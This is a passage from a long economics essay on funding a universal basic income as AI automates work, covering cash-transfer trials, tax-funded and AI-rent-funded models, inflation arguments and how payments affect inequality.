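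Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found a moderate fall in work. In the January 2026 revision, the share of recipients in the labour market was 4.1 percentage points lower than in the control group, and recipients worked one to two hours a week less. Their income apart from the payment was about $1,800 a year lower. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much, so a household's other income fell by about 28 cents for every dollar of the payment. The effects grew over the study's three years.

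Supporters had hoped that people would use the money to find better jobs, start businesses or study. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but they didn't start noticeably more. Their jobs were no better, even though the researchers asked about working conditions in detail. Their spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Their well-being improved in the first year but then fell back to the control group's level.

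The payment still served its purpose as an income floor, since recipients used most of it for ordinary spending. OpenResearch also reported that parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely. Because recipients would have paid little tax on the earnings they gave up, Vivalt and colleagues estimate that each dollar of public money was worth nearly a dollar to the people who received it. The trial is mainly evidence against the claim that basic income pays for itself by making people more productive.

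Smaller payments have generally changed work less. A scheme in Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid $400 a month for less than a year, and the Baby's First Years trial paid low-income mothers $333 a month for six years. Researchers found no significant effect on employment in either. The Eastern Cherokee tribe in North Carolina pays its adult members around $4,000 a year from casino profits. Researchers found no effect on whether parents worked, and children in these families stayed in education longer.

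In Germany, 122 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone received 1,200 euros a month for three years from June 2021. The German Institute for Economic Research, which evaluated the pilot, reported in 2025 that they had not cut their working hours compared with a control group of about 1,580 people. But 122 people are too few to establish whether the payments reduce work. If about 85 per cent of such people have jobs, chance could shift that share by six or seven percentage points in a group of this size, which is more than the fall in the OpenResearch trial.

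Finland instead tested whether unemployed people would find work sooner if they could keep their benefit after taking a job. In 2017 and 2018, it paid 560 euros a month to 2,000 randomly chosen people aged 25 to 58 who were already receiving unemployment benefits. The payment replaced benefits of about the same size, so most recipients were no richer while out of work. In *Removing Welfare Traps* (2022), Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen calculated that the scheme lowered the effective tax rate on taking a full-time job by 23 percentage points, yet they found no clear change in days worked during the first year. A change to the unemployment rules makes the second year's results harder to interpret. The trial is evidence against the idea that benefit rules keep most unemployed people from working, at least over a year.

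Alaska has the only long-running American program that pays nearly a whole population. The state gives its residents an annual dividend from its oil wealth, recently between $1,000 and $2,000. To estimate the dividend's effect, the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a combination of other states chosen to match its earlier record. Hoynes and Rothstein report that the study found no effect on employment. The 2022 published version also found that part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people work less when they receive money, but that everyone's extra spending creates jobs for others.

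A Canadian experiment in the 1970s suggests that paying a whole community can also have the opposite effect. Every resident of one rural town in Manitoba could claim a guaranteed income. Calnitsky and Latner re-examined the records in 2017 and found that work fell much more there than earlier researchers had found among scattered participants elsewhere in the province. They attributed the difference to the shared experience of the community. However, the Manitoba payment was much larger than Alaska's small dividend, and it shrank as people earned more, while the dividend doesn't depend on earnings.

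### What such trials cannot show

Altman and other donors funded some of these experiments, and oil, casinos or national taxpayers funded others, so no recipient's taxes rose noticeably because of the payment. A national scheme would have to tax many of the people it paid. Hoynes and Rothstein estimated that $12,000 a year for each adult would reduce hours worked by only 1.6 to 3.3 per cent, but that estimate includes only the effect of having more money. When they assumed that the payment shrank between the middle of the income scale and the top quarter, which works like a tax on those people, hours fell by about another 3 per cent.

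A trial with a thousand recipients scattered over two states is too small to change prices or wages. If everyone had another $10,000, landlords in cities with little spare housing might raise rents, and employers who struggled to fill unpleasant jobs might have to raise wages. A low-paid worker could lose some of the payment to higher rent but earn more at work.

Trials are also temporary, which could bias their results in either direction. People who know the money will stop after three years may hesitate to leave a good job, so a permanent payment could reduce work more. But a temporary payment gives people a reason to take time off or study while it lasts, so a trial could overstate the reduction. Because most trials choose people on low incomes, they can't show whether paying everybody would remove the stigma of claiming.

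### A model that includes the taxes

Economists simulate a national basic income because they can't run one for fifty years. Daruich and Fernández (2024), in *Universal Basic Income*, built a model of the American economy in which people live through twenty periods of four years. At 16 they choose between college and work. At 28 they have a child, whose skills depend partly on what they spend on the child's upbringing, and when the child turns 16 they hand over some savings. They retire at 64. Their wages move unpredictably, and a few people lose the ability to earn anything for a while or become extremely well paid.

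Daruich and Fernández use a general equilibrium model, meaning that wages, interest rates and taxes respond to what people do. They set it up to match American households around 2000, then checked it against evidence they had not used to build it. Lottery winners in the model cut their earnings by about $2 a year for every $100 of prize money, close to the $2.34 that researchers measured among real American winners.

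The numbers below come from the paper's 2022 revision. Every adult receives $8,000 a year in 2000 prices, or about $1,000 a month in 2020 prices. Existing benefits continue, and higher taxes on labour income cover the full cost, which starts at 18 per cent of GDP.

Daruich and Fernández first simulated something close to a trial, in which only one generation received the money and nobody was taxed to fund it. The recipients worked 9.6 per cent fewer hours, spent 6.7 per cent more on their children's skills, and were as well off as if their consumption had risen by 27 per cent. When that generation also had to pay the tax, it worked 17 per cent fewer hours, spent less on its children's skills and was worse off than without the scheme.

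The full national scheme raises the tax on an extra dollar of wages by 28.6 percentage points immediately and by a further 6.1 points later, which takes the average worker's rate from 32.5 per cent to about 67 per cent. People work and save less. Lower savings reduce capital, which lowers wages and the revenue from taxes on capital, so the tax on labour has to rise again. Parents also spend less on their children's skills, because the children will keep less of what they earn. In the long run, capital is 27 per cent lower, GDP is 20 per cent lower, and the same payment costs 28 per cent of GDP.

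Inequality still falls sharply. The variance of log after-tax income halves, and a child born in the poorest fifth has a slightly better chance of leaving it. On average, adults with the lowest skills gain 1.7 per cent of consumption, while the most skilled lose 13.2 per cent. Only about a quarter of adults would favour the scheme.

The table gives the average effect in several versions of the model, measured as the percentage change in consumption that people would find as good or bad as the policy.

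| Version of the model | Adults when the payment starts | People born in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version | −6.0 | −22.3 |
| Parents can't affect children's skills | −5.9 | −12.6 |
| The stock of capital stays constant | +2.4 | −4.2 |
| Both of these changes | +2.7 | −0.8 |
| People adjust their hours less when pay changes | −2.1 | −11.7 |

Later generations do much worse than people who are adults at the start, because they grow up with less spending on their skills, inherit less and enter an economy with less capital. Lower skills account for much of their loss, and the shrinking capital stock accounts for even more. The results also depend heavily on how strongly people react to taxes (last row), which economists disagree about.

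The choice of tax also matters. When a tax on consumption pays for the same basic income, every generation gains on average. Daruich and Fernández attribute these gains to a tax system that relies less on taxing wages, and argue that the country could get them from the tax change alone.

Daruich and Fernández cite two studies with similar models, by Conesa and colleagues and by Luduvice, that instead found long-run gains from payments of a similar size. Both used consumption taxes and left out the link between parents' spending and children's skills. The economist Gustavo Ventura, quoted by the writer Daniela Blei, says such research shows basic income to be "generically a bad idea", which is too strong given those two results. The first version of Daruich and Fernández's paper, in 2020, found that older people gained, whereas the 2022 revision found that every generation loses on average.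 Both versions found a loss to later generations.

Daruich and Fernández model automation as a higher risk that workers lose all ability to earn, at rates that research on automation suggests, and then introduce the payment. People who are already adults when it starts still lose on average, but by less than in the standard version of the model, because they chose their education and savings when the risk was lower and can't redo those choices. People born later, who can plan for the risk, lose even more than in the standard version.

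This is weaker evidence about AI than it may appear. The model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between capital and labour, so each receives a fixed share of income. Workers can lose their jobs, but machines don't produce more to make up for it and their owners' share of income doesn't grow. Taxes on labour also fund the payment, even when labour is doing worse. Daruich and Fernández acknowledge that they did not design the model to understand automation. The model is more useful as a warning about the present, when wages are still most people's main income and the obvious thing to tax.

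### Salaries, timing and the rival proposal

AI may first displace people whose salaries are far above any modest basic income. Quartz cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that 6 to 7 per cent of workers will lose their jobs, with programmers, accountants, auditors and legal assistants among the most exposed. A legal assistant who lives alone and used to earn $60,000 would still have to pay rent, but a $10,000 basic income would replace only a sixth of the lost salary.

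The loss could spread through the economy. The highest-earning tenth of American households accounted for nearly half of consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, according to Moody's Analytics. Martin Ford, the author of *Rise of the Robots*, told Quartz that losing a good part of those households' income would have a "massive impact", and a small universal payment would replace little of that income.

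Defenders of an income floor can answer that it was never meant to preserve salaries. It also goes further in larger households, because each person receives a payment. If children received the full amount, a family of four would have $40,000, which is two thirds of the legal assistant's old wage. But this helps parents much more than single people, and it is little help with a mortgage that a family took out on two professional salaries.

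Bourne calls it fruitless to debate "a bigger new entitlement we cannot currently afford" as a remedy for job losses that haven't happened. He adds that people worked less even in the modest American trials, with little sign of more entrepreneurship or lasting gains in mental health. Low unemployment supports his view that the debate is premature.

One reply is that waiting is also risky. Ford's main worry, according to Quartz, is that AI may be able to replace office workers before it can produce much growth. Unemployment would then rise before there was extra output to pay for a response, and a recession might even slow AI's progress. Setting up a payment system and a new tax takes years, which is a reason to prepare them early even if payments start later. Widerquist argues for a basic income on grounds that don't depend on AI.

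Even a small basic income could make people worse off. In Daruich and Fernández's model, when adults received just $100 a year, paid for by a tax on wages, existing adults lost very slightly on average and later generations lost 0.32 per cent of consumption. Making the wage tax slightly more progressive, however, made existing adults better off, although later generations still lost a little. A government that wants to help poorer workers now may do better to change tax rates than to pay everyone.

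Stronger unemployment insurance is the main alternative to a basic income for people who lose good jobs. American unemployment insurance usually replaces less than half of a lost wage, and in most states it lasts at most 26 weeks. If 7 per cent of the labour force of about 170 million people lost their jobs, paying each of them $40,000 for a year would cost about $480 billion, a seventh of the cost of giving every resident $10,000. The legal assistant would get two thirds of their old salary.

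Unlike a basic income, unemployment insurance misses new graduates and many self-employed people, and it ends when someone takes a job, which gives people a reason to delay. Vivalt and colleagues note that the extra 0.8 months without work in their trial was small compared with the increases found when governments extend unemployment benefits. Governments could cover new graduates and let people keep part of the benefit after they start work, but each change would make the insurance more expensive and more like a basic income.

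Insurance, like a guaranteed minimum income, loses its cost advantage as more people lose their jobs. At $40,000 a person, it would cost as much as the universal payment once about 85 million people, half the labour force, were claiming it. Only the other half would then be earning wages to pay for it.

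## How much could an automated economy pay each person?

If machines take over most paid work, taxes on wages can't fund a universal payment, so the money has to come from what the machines produce. The amount each person could receive depends on output per person and the share of it the state pays out.

The American economy was producing $33.01 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026), a summary of official figures by the Republicans on Congress's Joint Economic Committee. *Total Population* (2026), a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, puts the population at about 343 million, so output is about $96,200 a person. Paying everyone $60,000 a year would take 62 per cent of output. Paying everyone $24,000 would take a quarter of output, or $8.3 trillion, which is more than the whole federal budget.

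To pay each person $60,000 a year from a quarter of output, the economy must produce $240,000 a person in today's prices, about two and a half times the current $96,200. The number of years needed to reach that level is log(240,000 ÷ 96,200) ÷ log(1 + annual growth rate). The table uses the same formula for other shares of output.

| Share of output paid out | Output per person needed | Years at 2% growth | Years at 5% | Years at 10% |
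|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $600,000 | 92 | 38 | 19 |
| 25% | $240,000 | 46 | 19 | 10 |
| 50% | $120,000 | 11 | 5 | 2 |

When growth is slow, the share of output paid out makes a large difference. At 2 per cent growth a year, doubling it from 25 to 50 per cent brings the payment forward by 35 years. Paying only adults, about three quarters of the population, would lower the output needed at a 25 per cent share to about $180,000 a person and cut the wait at 2 per cent growth from 46 years to 32.

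Output per person rose 1.8 per cent over the year to the third quarter, according to FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2026), so 2 per cent is close to today's pace. Total output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in that quarter, partly because of investment in AI (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). But the rate had been 2.2 per cent a quarter earlier.

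Few forecasters expect the growth rates in the faster columns. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* collected predictions from economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public, and the median respondent in every group expected total output to grow by 2.5 per cent a year. The experts expected only about 4 per cent even if AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, which would bring $240,000 a person in roughly 25 years. In Korinek and Suh's scenario where machines learn to do every task, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year, and at that rate it would take less than six years. The experts disagree mostly about what highly capable AI would do for the economy, so evidence that AI is improving quickly is not enough to show which growth rate to expect.

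Very fast growth also uses up output, because the economy has to build the machines. To grow at 18 per cent, the economy in Korinek and Suh's model saves 56 per cent of its output, which leaves 44 per cent for consumption. If recipients spent a payment worth a quarter of output, they would account for more than half of all consumption. A government may therefore have to choose between paying out a large share of output now and having a larger economy later.

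### Nayebi's model of a payment funded by AI

These calculations leave out how the state would get the money. In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025, revised 2026), Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University calculates how productive AI must become before the state's existing claim on capital income could fund a basic income. He assumes the worst case for workers, in which no new kinds of job appear.

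In his model, producing anything takes many different tasks. Machines do 42 per cent of them and people do the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.66, so plenty of one task doesn't make up for a shortage of another. γ (gamma) is the productivity of AI on the automated tasks relative to today's automation, so γ is 1 now. A higher γ raises R, the share of national income that goes to capital.

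The state obtains a fraction Θ (theta) of capital's income, through taxes or through ownership. This is the effective public capture. Some of the income, a fraction c, goes on running and training AI systems, on safety and on complying with regulations. What remains can fund the payment:

payment as a share of output = Θ × (1 − c) × R

Nayebi then solves for the value of γ at which this covers a payment worth a share b of output. In a slightly rearranged form, his threshold is:

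γ* = (1/α) × (Aκ)^(1−σ) × [b / (Θ(1 − c))]^σ

Here α is the automated share of tasks, σ is the elasticity, A is the general level of productivity (about 1.07), and κ is the value of the capital stock divided by yearly output (about 3.3). With these numbers, everything before the square bracket equals 3.65.

Nayebi assumes a payment of $12,000 a year to every American adult, which would total 11 per cent of GDP. He sets Θ at 14.5 per cent, roughly the share of profits that American companies pay in federal tax, and c at 60 per cent, based partly on outside estimates of OpenAI's costs. The bracket is then 0.11 ÷ (0.145 × 0.4), or 1.9, and the threshold is 5.6, so AI would have to be 5.6 times as productive on automated tasks as today's automation. Other plausible values of c give thresholds from 4.8 to 7.6.

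If public capture rose to a third, the threshold would fall to 3.2. The first increases in capture lower the threshold most, because the exponent σ is below 1, and Nayebi concludes that a government can get most of the benefit without nationalising AI companies. Smaller payments could be funded with less capable AI, and the formula gives a threshold of 3.5 for a payment half as large and 1.8 for one worth 2 per cent of GDP.

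The 2025 version also projected that AI capability would cross the threshold in the late 2020s if it doubled every year, or in 2052 if it doubled every ten years. Nayebi dropped these dates from the revision, which was sensible because nobody measures γ. He now suggests that statistical agencies try to estimate it.

### Why concentrated markets make funding easier

If a few firms dominate AI, they can charge well above their costs, and the state can draw on their extra profits. In Nayebi's version with few firms, the size of these profits relative to output depends on the firms' market shares and on how strongly buyers react to prices. With his central value for that reaction, four equal firms would earn extra profits of 25 per cent of output, ten firms 10 per cent and twenty-five firms 4 per cent. The threshold therefore rises steeply when a monopoly gives way to a handful of rivals, and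 much less when ten firms become twenty-five.

The extra profits come from higher prices, which people living on the payment would also have to pay. A government could fund a larger payment this way and still leave them able to buy less.

The 2025 version recommended "strategically managing market competition". In the revision, Nayebi warns against reading this as advice to tolerate monopolies. Concentrated markets can lock customers in, keep new firms out and leave governments dependent on a few suppliers. His calculation does not count losses to consumers, workers or innovation. He argues that if regulators open up the market, governments will need better ways of collecting revenue to replace the lost profits.

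### Why better AI can't replace public capture

The term in square brackets in Nayebi's formula is R, the share of national income that capital must receive for the payment to be affordable. At today's rate of public capture, R is 1.9, so capital would have to receive 190 per cent of national income, which is impossible. The table lists his thresholds for an 11 per cent payment and the capital share each one requires. He uses the countries' tax rates as rough stand-ins for public capture.

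| Public capture | AI productivity needed (today = 1) | Capital's share of income at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5% (United States) | 5.6 | 190% |
| 17% (Singapore) | 5.0 | 162% |
| 22% (Norway) | 4.2 | 125% |
| 29.7% (Japan) | 3.5 | 93% |
| 33% | 3.2 | 83% |

If costs were 60 per cent, public capture would have to reach at least 27.5 per cent for any AI system to fund the payment from capital's income. At that minimum, capital would have to receive all national income and workers none.

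Whatever the model's other assumptions, the payment's share of output can never exceed the rate of public capture, because capital's income can't exceed output. A payment worth a quarter of output needs a capture rate of at least 25 per cent, however capable AI becomes. If costs absorb 60 per cent of capital's income, the minimum rises to 62.5 per cent.

Growth can still make up for a low capture rate, but slowly. At 14.5 per cent capture, even with no costs and all income going to capital, a $60,000 payment requires output of about $414,000 a person. Reaching that would take 74 years at 2 per cent growth and 15 years at 10 per cent. With Nayebi's costs, the state could pay out at most 5.8 per cent of output, so the same payment would require more than $1 million a person. That limit is probably too low, because the money AI companies spend on chips and electricity is income for other firms,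 which the state can also tax. The taxes that could increase the capture rate have problems of their own, and the main alternative is public ownership.

The thresholds are less reliable than the limit. In most models, making machines more productive has the same effect as adding more machines. When tasks are complements, this makes human work scarcer and reduces capital's share, as happened to the owners' share in the village with an elasticity of 0.5. Nayebi recognised in the 2025 version that a direct boost to capital would fade for this reason. He instead made γ raise the weight of automated tasks in production, which ensures that capital's share rises as AI improves.

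That choice means, oddly, that a higher γ lowers output unless the economy adds machines or workers, because giving automated tasks more weight means each unit of output requires more machine work. With Nayebi's numbers, raising γ from 1 to 3.2 would cut output by more than 60 per cent before the stock of machines adjusted. The state would then be paying out 11 per cent of a much smaller economy. The thresholds of 5.6 and 3.2 are therefore poor targets for AI progress, though his point that capture has to rise along with capability holds without them.

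### Can abundance prevent inflation?

A government that promises more than it collects has to borrow or create money. If it pays out 11 per cent of output and collects 5.8 per cent, it borrows the other 5.2 per cent every year. As long as the economy grows faster than the interest rate, the debt eventually settles at a fixed multiple of output, about 2.7 with growth of 5 per cent and interest of 3 per cent. If the interest rate is higher than growth, the debt keeps growing faster than the economy. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds in its simulations that debt grows this way when a state promises a universal income on too small a tax base, while states that tax enough stay solvent. The simulation assumes that the economy always produces as much as it can, so it leaves out recessions.

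Musk's April post compares machine output with "the increase in the money supply", which suggests that he meant to fund the payments with newly created money. By June he was proposing direct payments from the Treasury, as Mullick (2026) reports in *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy*. But the Treasury can fund a payment from taxes, loans or new money, and the effect on prices depends on which it uses.

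His reasoning follows a standard formula in which the price level equals the amount of money times how often people spend it in a year, divided by output. If money grows by 8 per cent and output by 10 per cent, prices fall by about 2 per cent. The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics* describes this as reducing prices to a simple ratio. Henry George School's *WHAT WOULD HENRY GEORGE SAY?* grants that the argument has some merit in theory, because inflation generally means that spending power has grown faster than the supply of goods.

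The formula also shows how much new money a government could hand out. Suppose an economy bakes 1,000 loaves a year, and people buy them with 1,000 coins, spending each coin once. To fund a quarter of all spending with new money, the government must create 333 coins, for a total of 1,333. The price of a loaf stays at one coin only if bakers produce 1,333 loaves. The following year the government must create another 444 coins, and output must rise by a third again. No forecast or scenario mentioned so far has growth close to that rate.

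Slower growth would allow a smaller payment. At 10 per cent growth, the government could create enough money each year to pay out about 9 per cent of output without raising prices. At 2 per cent growth, it could pay out about 2 per cent, or $1,900 a person at today's output. The actual amounts would be smaller, because commercial banks also create money when they lend.

Creating this money also has a cost. If the government created no coins and output grew by 10 per cent, the price of a loaf would fall by 9 per cent, and everyone with coins or a fixed wage could buy more. By creating money, the government takes that gain away from them and shares it out through the payment. The cost falls on people with cash and bank deposits, and very little of it falls on someone whose fortune consists of robots and company shares.

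A tax-funded payment can push prices up even though it adds no money to the economy. Suppose the state takes 100 from rich people who would have spent 10 of it and saved the rest, then gives it to people who spend 90 of it. Consumer spending rises by 80. If factories and robots have spare capacity, they can produce the extra goods. If they don't, either prices rise or the economy must make fewer machines and more consumer goods, which slows later growth.

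Widerquist objects to Musk's claim on similar grounds. He accepts that abundance might prevent inflation but calls the prediction "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking". At some point, he argues, a government will have to discourage spending by wealthier people to make room for extra spending by those who gain, and well-targeted taxes are the best tool. Targeting is difficult because a tax that rich people pay out of their savings raises money without freeing many consumer goods, while a tax on their consumption frees goods directly.

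Recent prices don't yet support Musk's view. In late 2025, Fortune (2025) reported his guess that output would grow faster than the money supply within three years, perhaps followed by falling prices. Analysts quoted in the same article mostly expected AI to slow inflation but not make prices fall. Inflation was about 3 per cent at the time. By October 2026 it was 3.8 per cent on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure, according to Brown. Companies are spending heavily on data centres and software, which adds to demand before the new capacity adds much to supply. These figures are weak evidence about an economy where machines do most of the work, but a large payment started during the transition would add to demand before supply had caught up.

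Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* agrees with Musk that AI will push prices down, but opposes the payment because people would stay at home when they should be moving into new jobs. This argument assumes there will be jobs worth moving into, which the wage models call into question. But if the article is right about the transition, the payment would also raise some prices, because the economy would lose workers while it still needed them.

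### Goods that machines can't multiply

Even if average prices fall, some may rise a great deal. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk's vision of a society that no longer needs money draws on Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines have ended scarcity. At the White House in September, Musk predicted that AI would give people better healthcare than he gets himself (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*). That is plausible for diagnosis, because one good program can serve any number of patients, but machines can't expand the supply of city-centre flats or seaside houses in the same way.

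How much of a payment goes to goods in fixed supply, such as housing in good locations, depends on how people use the money they save elsewhere. Suppose a household spends 30,000 a year on goods that machines make, and their price halves. If the household buys twice as much, it still spends 30,000 and has no extra money for a better location. If it buys only a fifth more, it spends 18,000 and can put the other 12,000 towards housing. If other households do the same, rents rise because the number of good locations is fixed.

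*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) derives this result in a formal model. Income from owning scarce assets rises only if automation still frees resources after people have bought more of the cheaper goods. The gains go to the people who own those assets. Computing power earns a lasting rent only if it stays scarce. The model's numbers are simulations, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a real city.

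In the village from the first section, output rose tenfold and a universal payment of 75,000 replaced a wage of 50,000. Suppose the village has one plot of land for each of its 100 residents, and land earns a tenth of output both before and after the rise. The rent on an average plot then goes from 7,500 to 75,000. It used to take 15 per cent of a worker's wage, and it now takes the entire payment. The ten owners, with about 6.8 million each, can outbid everyone else.

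Former workers in that village would have more of everything that machines make, but would live on much smaller plots. The size of the payment determines how much people can buy of the goods that machines can multiply, but the payment's share of output matters more for land, because people bid against each other for it. Land's own share of output could change, however. Robots could build taller housing and faster railways, which would make more land useful if planning rules allowed it.

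The price of human services could rise or fall. If wages collapsed as Korinek and Suh describe, care or teaching by a person would become cheap. But people with a secure $60,000 a year have less reason to take a tiring job, so nursing homes would have to offer higher wages to attract them. The payment would then raise the price of the services its older recipients need most.

These differences matter when a government decides how the payment should change over time. Suppose the average household spends 80 per cent of its budget on machine-made goods and 20 per cent on rent. If the price of those goods halves and rents double, average prices fall by 20 per cent. A $60,000 payment that follows average prices would drop to $48,000, but a tenant who had spent half of the original payment on rent would need $75,000 to live as before.

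Growiec and colleagues suggest considering a payment tied to total output or total capital. If output per person grew 5 per cent a year for thirty years, a $10,000 payment that rose only with prices would buy what it buys today, but it would fall from 10.4 to 2.4 per cent of output. If it rose with output per person instead, it would be worth about $43,000 in today's prices, and its recipients could compete for housing as well as they can now.

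## Would an equal payment narrow the gap or only lift the floor?

The payment's share of output also determines how much it reduces inequality. In a hypothetical village of ten people, one person owns all the machines and land. Before automation, the village produces 100 a year, of which 60 goes to wages, and all ten people, including the owner, earn 6 each. The owner also receives the remaining 40 as income from capital, for a total of 46, which is 7.7 times as much as each of the other nine.

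Automation then triples output to 300 and halves wages to 30. Everyone now earns 3 in wages, and the owner's total income is 273. The village taxes all income, including wages, at a flat 20 per cent and divides the revenue equally. The tax raises 60, which gives each person 6. A worker pays 0.6 in tax and ends up with 8.4, while the owner pays 54.6 and ends up with 224.4.

The table gives the results at other tax rates, to the nearest per cent.

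| | Payment | Each worker has | Owner has | Owner's multiple of a worker | Difference | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0 | 6 | 46 | 7.7 | 40 | 0.36 |
| After, no tax | 0 | 3 | 273 | 91 | 270 | 0.81 |
| After, 11% tax | 3.3 | 6 | 246 | 41 | 240 | 0.72 |
| After, 30% tax | 9 | 11.1 | 200 | 18 | 189 | 0.57 |
| After, 56% tax | 16.7 | 18 | 138 | 7.7 | 120 | 0.36 |
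| After, 85% tax | 25.6 | 26 | 66 | 2.5 | 40 | 0.12 |

A tax of 11 per cent is enough to restore the workers' old income, but restoring the old ratio between the owner's income and a worker's takes 56 per cent. At any tax rate between the two, every worker is richer than before automation, but inequality is greater. At 30 per cent, for example, workers have nearly twice their old income, while the owner has 18 times as much as a worker, up from 7.7. Reducing the absolute income gap to its old size of 40 takes a tax of 85 per cent, and even then the owner has more than the original 46.

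These figures assume that output stays at 300 whatever the tax rate, but high taxes may shrink it. If a 56 per cent tax halved everyone's income before tax, the owner would still have 7.7 times as much as a worker, but each worker would have 9 instead of 18.

### How the tax rate changes the Gini coefficient

Suppose two people's incomes differ by 100. A 30 per cent tax cuts the difference to 70, and the payment leaves it at 70 because both people receive the same amount. This is true of every pair of people. Average income doesn't change, because the government hands back everything it collects. The Gini coefficient compares the average gap with the average income, so it also falls by 30 per cent:

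Gini after = (1 − tax rate) × Gini before

In *Poverty, redistribution, and the middle class*, the sociologist Guillermina Jasso (2024) tested such a scheme on a more realistic spread of incomes. A tax rate of 22.5 per cent lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.276 to 0.213, and a rate of 30 per cent lowered it to 0.192, almost exactly as the rule predicts. The tax rate also sets the floor. At a rate of 30 per cent, someone with no other income receives 30 per cent of the average income. Everyone below the average gains and everyone above it loses.

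Other ways of guaranteeing a minimum can widen the gap. Jasso also looked at a switch to a distribution in which nobody has less than half the average income. The poorest 17 per cent and the richest 8 per cent gained, while the 75 per cent in between lost. The Gini coefficient rose to 0.333, and the top 1 per cent's share of income rose from 3.4 to 10 per cent.

If capital comes to earn all income, Trammell and Patel expect a Gini coefficient of 0.75 on their lower estimate and 0.95 on their higher one. Under the rule, returning to today's American figure of 0.42 would take a tax rate of 44 per cent in the first case and 56 per cent in the second. But the 0.42 is measured before redistribution, and existing taxes and benefits already make incomes more equal. If these bring the figure down to 0.38, say, matching it would take 49 or 60 per cent.

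Smaller payments would leave inequality very high. A payment worth 11 per cent of output, the size used in Nayebi's calculations, would lower a Gini coefficient from 0.95 to 0.85. One worth a quarter of output, which could be $60,000 a year in a richer economy, would lower it to 0.71, still above the highest national figure on record, 0.63.

Public opinion might not support the tax rates needed to narrow the gap further. Jasso's figure of 22.5 per cent came from a 2009 survey of German earners, who reported what take-home income they thought would be fair for themselves. That rate would reduce inequality only from 0.95 to 0.74. But they were judging taxes on wages, and Trammell and Patel point out that people see inequality from capital, especially inherited capital, as less fair.

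A tax that slows growth could also increase inequality if the rate is high enough. *Growth versus equity in a stochastic multiplicative wealth model* (dos Santos, 2026) models fortunes that grow at an average rate but also rise and fall by luck, while the government taxes wealth and shares out the revenue equally. Higher taxes reduce the average return but not the effect of luck, so luck matters relatively more and can widen the gaps between fortunes again. In one simulation, the Gini coefficient for wealth fell to about 0.20 at a tax rate of 56 per cent, then rose at higher rates.

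At that point, however, the tax was destroying 62 per cent of average wealth in every period. The paper gives a fairly low threshold for the effect, but its equation implies that inequality starts to rise only if some tax rate below 100 per cent would destroy all wealth in a single period. A tax could slow growth a great deal without coming close to that.

### Is an equal payment neutral by itself?

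Growiec and colleagues measure inequality by the variance of incomes, which they calculate by dividing each person's income by the average, squaring its distance from 1 and averaging the results. Before automation, the village's variance is 1.44. After automation without a tax, the owner has 9.1 times the average income and each worker has 0.1 times, which raises the variance to 7.29.

The advantage of variance is that it can be split by source of income. With only capital and wages, and leaving out AI software, which they treat as a third source, their formula is:

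variance = (capital's share)² × variance of capital income + (wages' share)² × variance of wages + overlap

The shares are fractions of total income after taxes and payments. The overlap term is positive when people with high wages also own more capital, which they tend to do. Capital income is more unequal than wages. As automation raises capital's share, inequality in capital income gets more weight and wage inequality gets less.

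In the village, wages are equal, so only the capital term matters. The variance of capital income is 9, because one person has ten times the average and the others have none. Before automation, capital's share is 40 per cent, so the capital term is 0.4² × 9, or 1.44. After automation, the share is 90 per cent and the term rises to 0.9² × 9, or 7.29. A 56 per cent tax brings the owner's after-tax capital income back to about 40 per cent of all income, so inequality returns to its old level.

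Growiec and colleagues then state that a universal payment "alone is neutral for inequality", because adding the same amount to everyone's income leaves the variance unchanged. Suppose the untaxed village receives 300 from outside, perhaps from an oil company, and pays each person 30. The owner now has 303 and each worker has 33. The difference is still 270, but the owner now has about 9 times a worker's income, down from 91 times.

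Their claim is correct for differences in money but not for inequality relative to the average, which their own formula measures. The payment doubles total income, so capital's share falls from 90 to 45 per cent, the variance falls from 7.29 to 1.82, and the Gini coefficient halves. They concede in a footnote that the Gini coefficient would be "slightly affected", but the effect is slight only if the payment is small. An equal payment from outside reduces the Gini coefficient by a percentage equal to the payment's share of total income.

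The disagreement is partly about what inequality means. *The evolution of global inequality* (Bosmans, Decancq and Decoster, 2011) explains that relative inequality stays the same when all incomes change by the same percentage, while absolute inequality stays the same when they all change by the same amount. The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm called relative measures "rightist" and absolute ones "leftist". Most researchers use relative measures. Developing Economics' *Unequal inequalities revisited* (2017) gives an example in favour of relative measures from the economist S. Subramanian. One person has nothing and another has $1 million, and then each receives $1 million. The difference between them is still $1 million, but few people would call the two situations equally unequal.

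Growiec and colleagues make a stronger case when they argue that the effect of a payment depends on how a government funds it. If the village taxed only wages, everyone would pay the same tax and get the same amount back, so nothing would change. A tax on capital income alone would have the same effect as the tax on all income in the table. They also calculate that inequality would fall less if revenue from a capital tax subsidised wages instead of funding an equal payment, since people with higher wages would receive more, and that inequality would rise if the revenue subsidised AI.

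### How a payment tied to prices loses ground

Indexation determines how a payment changes from year to year. Suppose the village taxes income at 56 per cent, which pays everyone 16.7, and promises only that the payment will keep up with prices. Wages and capital income both grow by 5 per cent a year for twenty years, and the village cuts the tax to the rate needed to cover the payment.

| | At the start | After 20 years |
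|---|---|---|
| Average income | 30 | 80 |
| Payment | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Payment as a share of output | 56% | 21% |
| Each worker has | 18 | 23 |
| Owner has | 138 | 589 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.36 | 0.64 |

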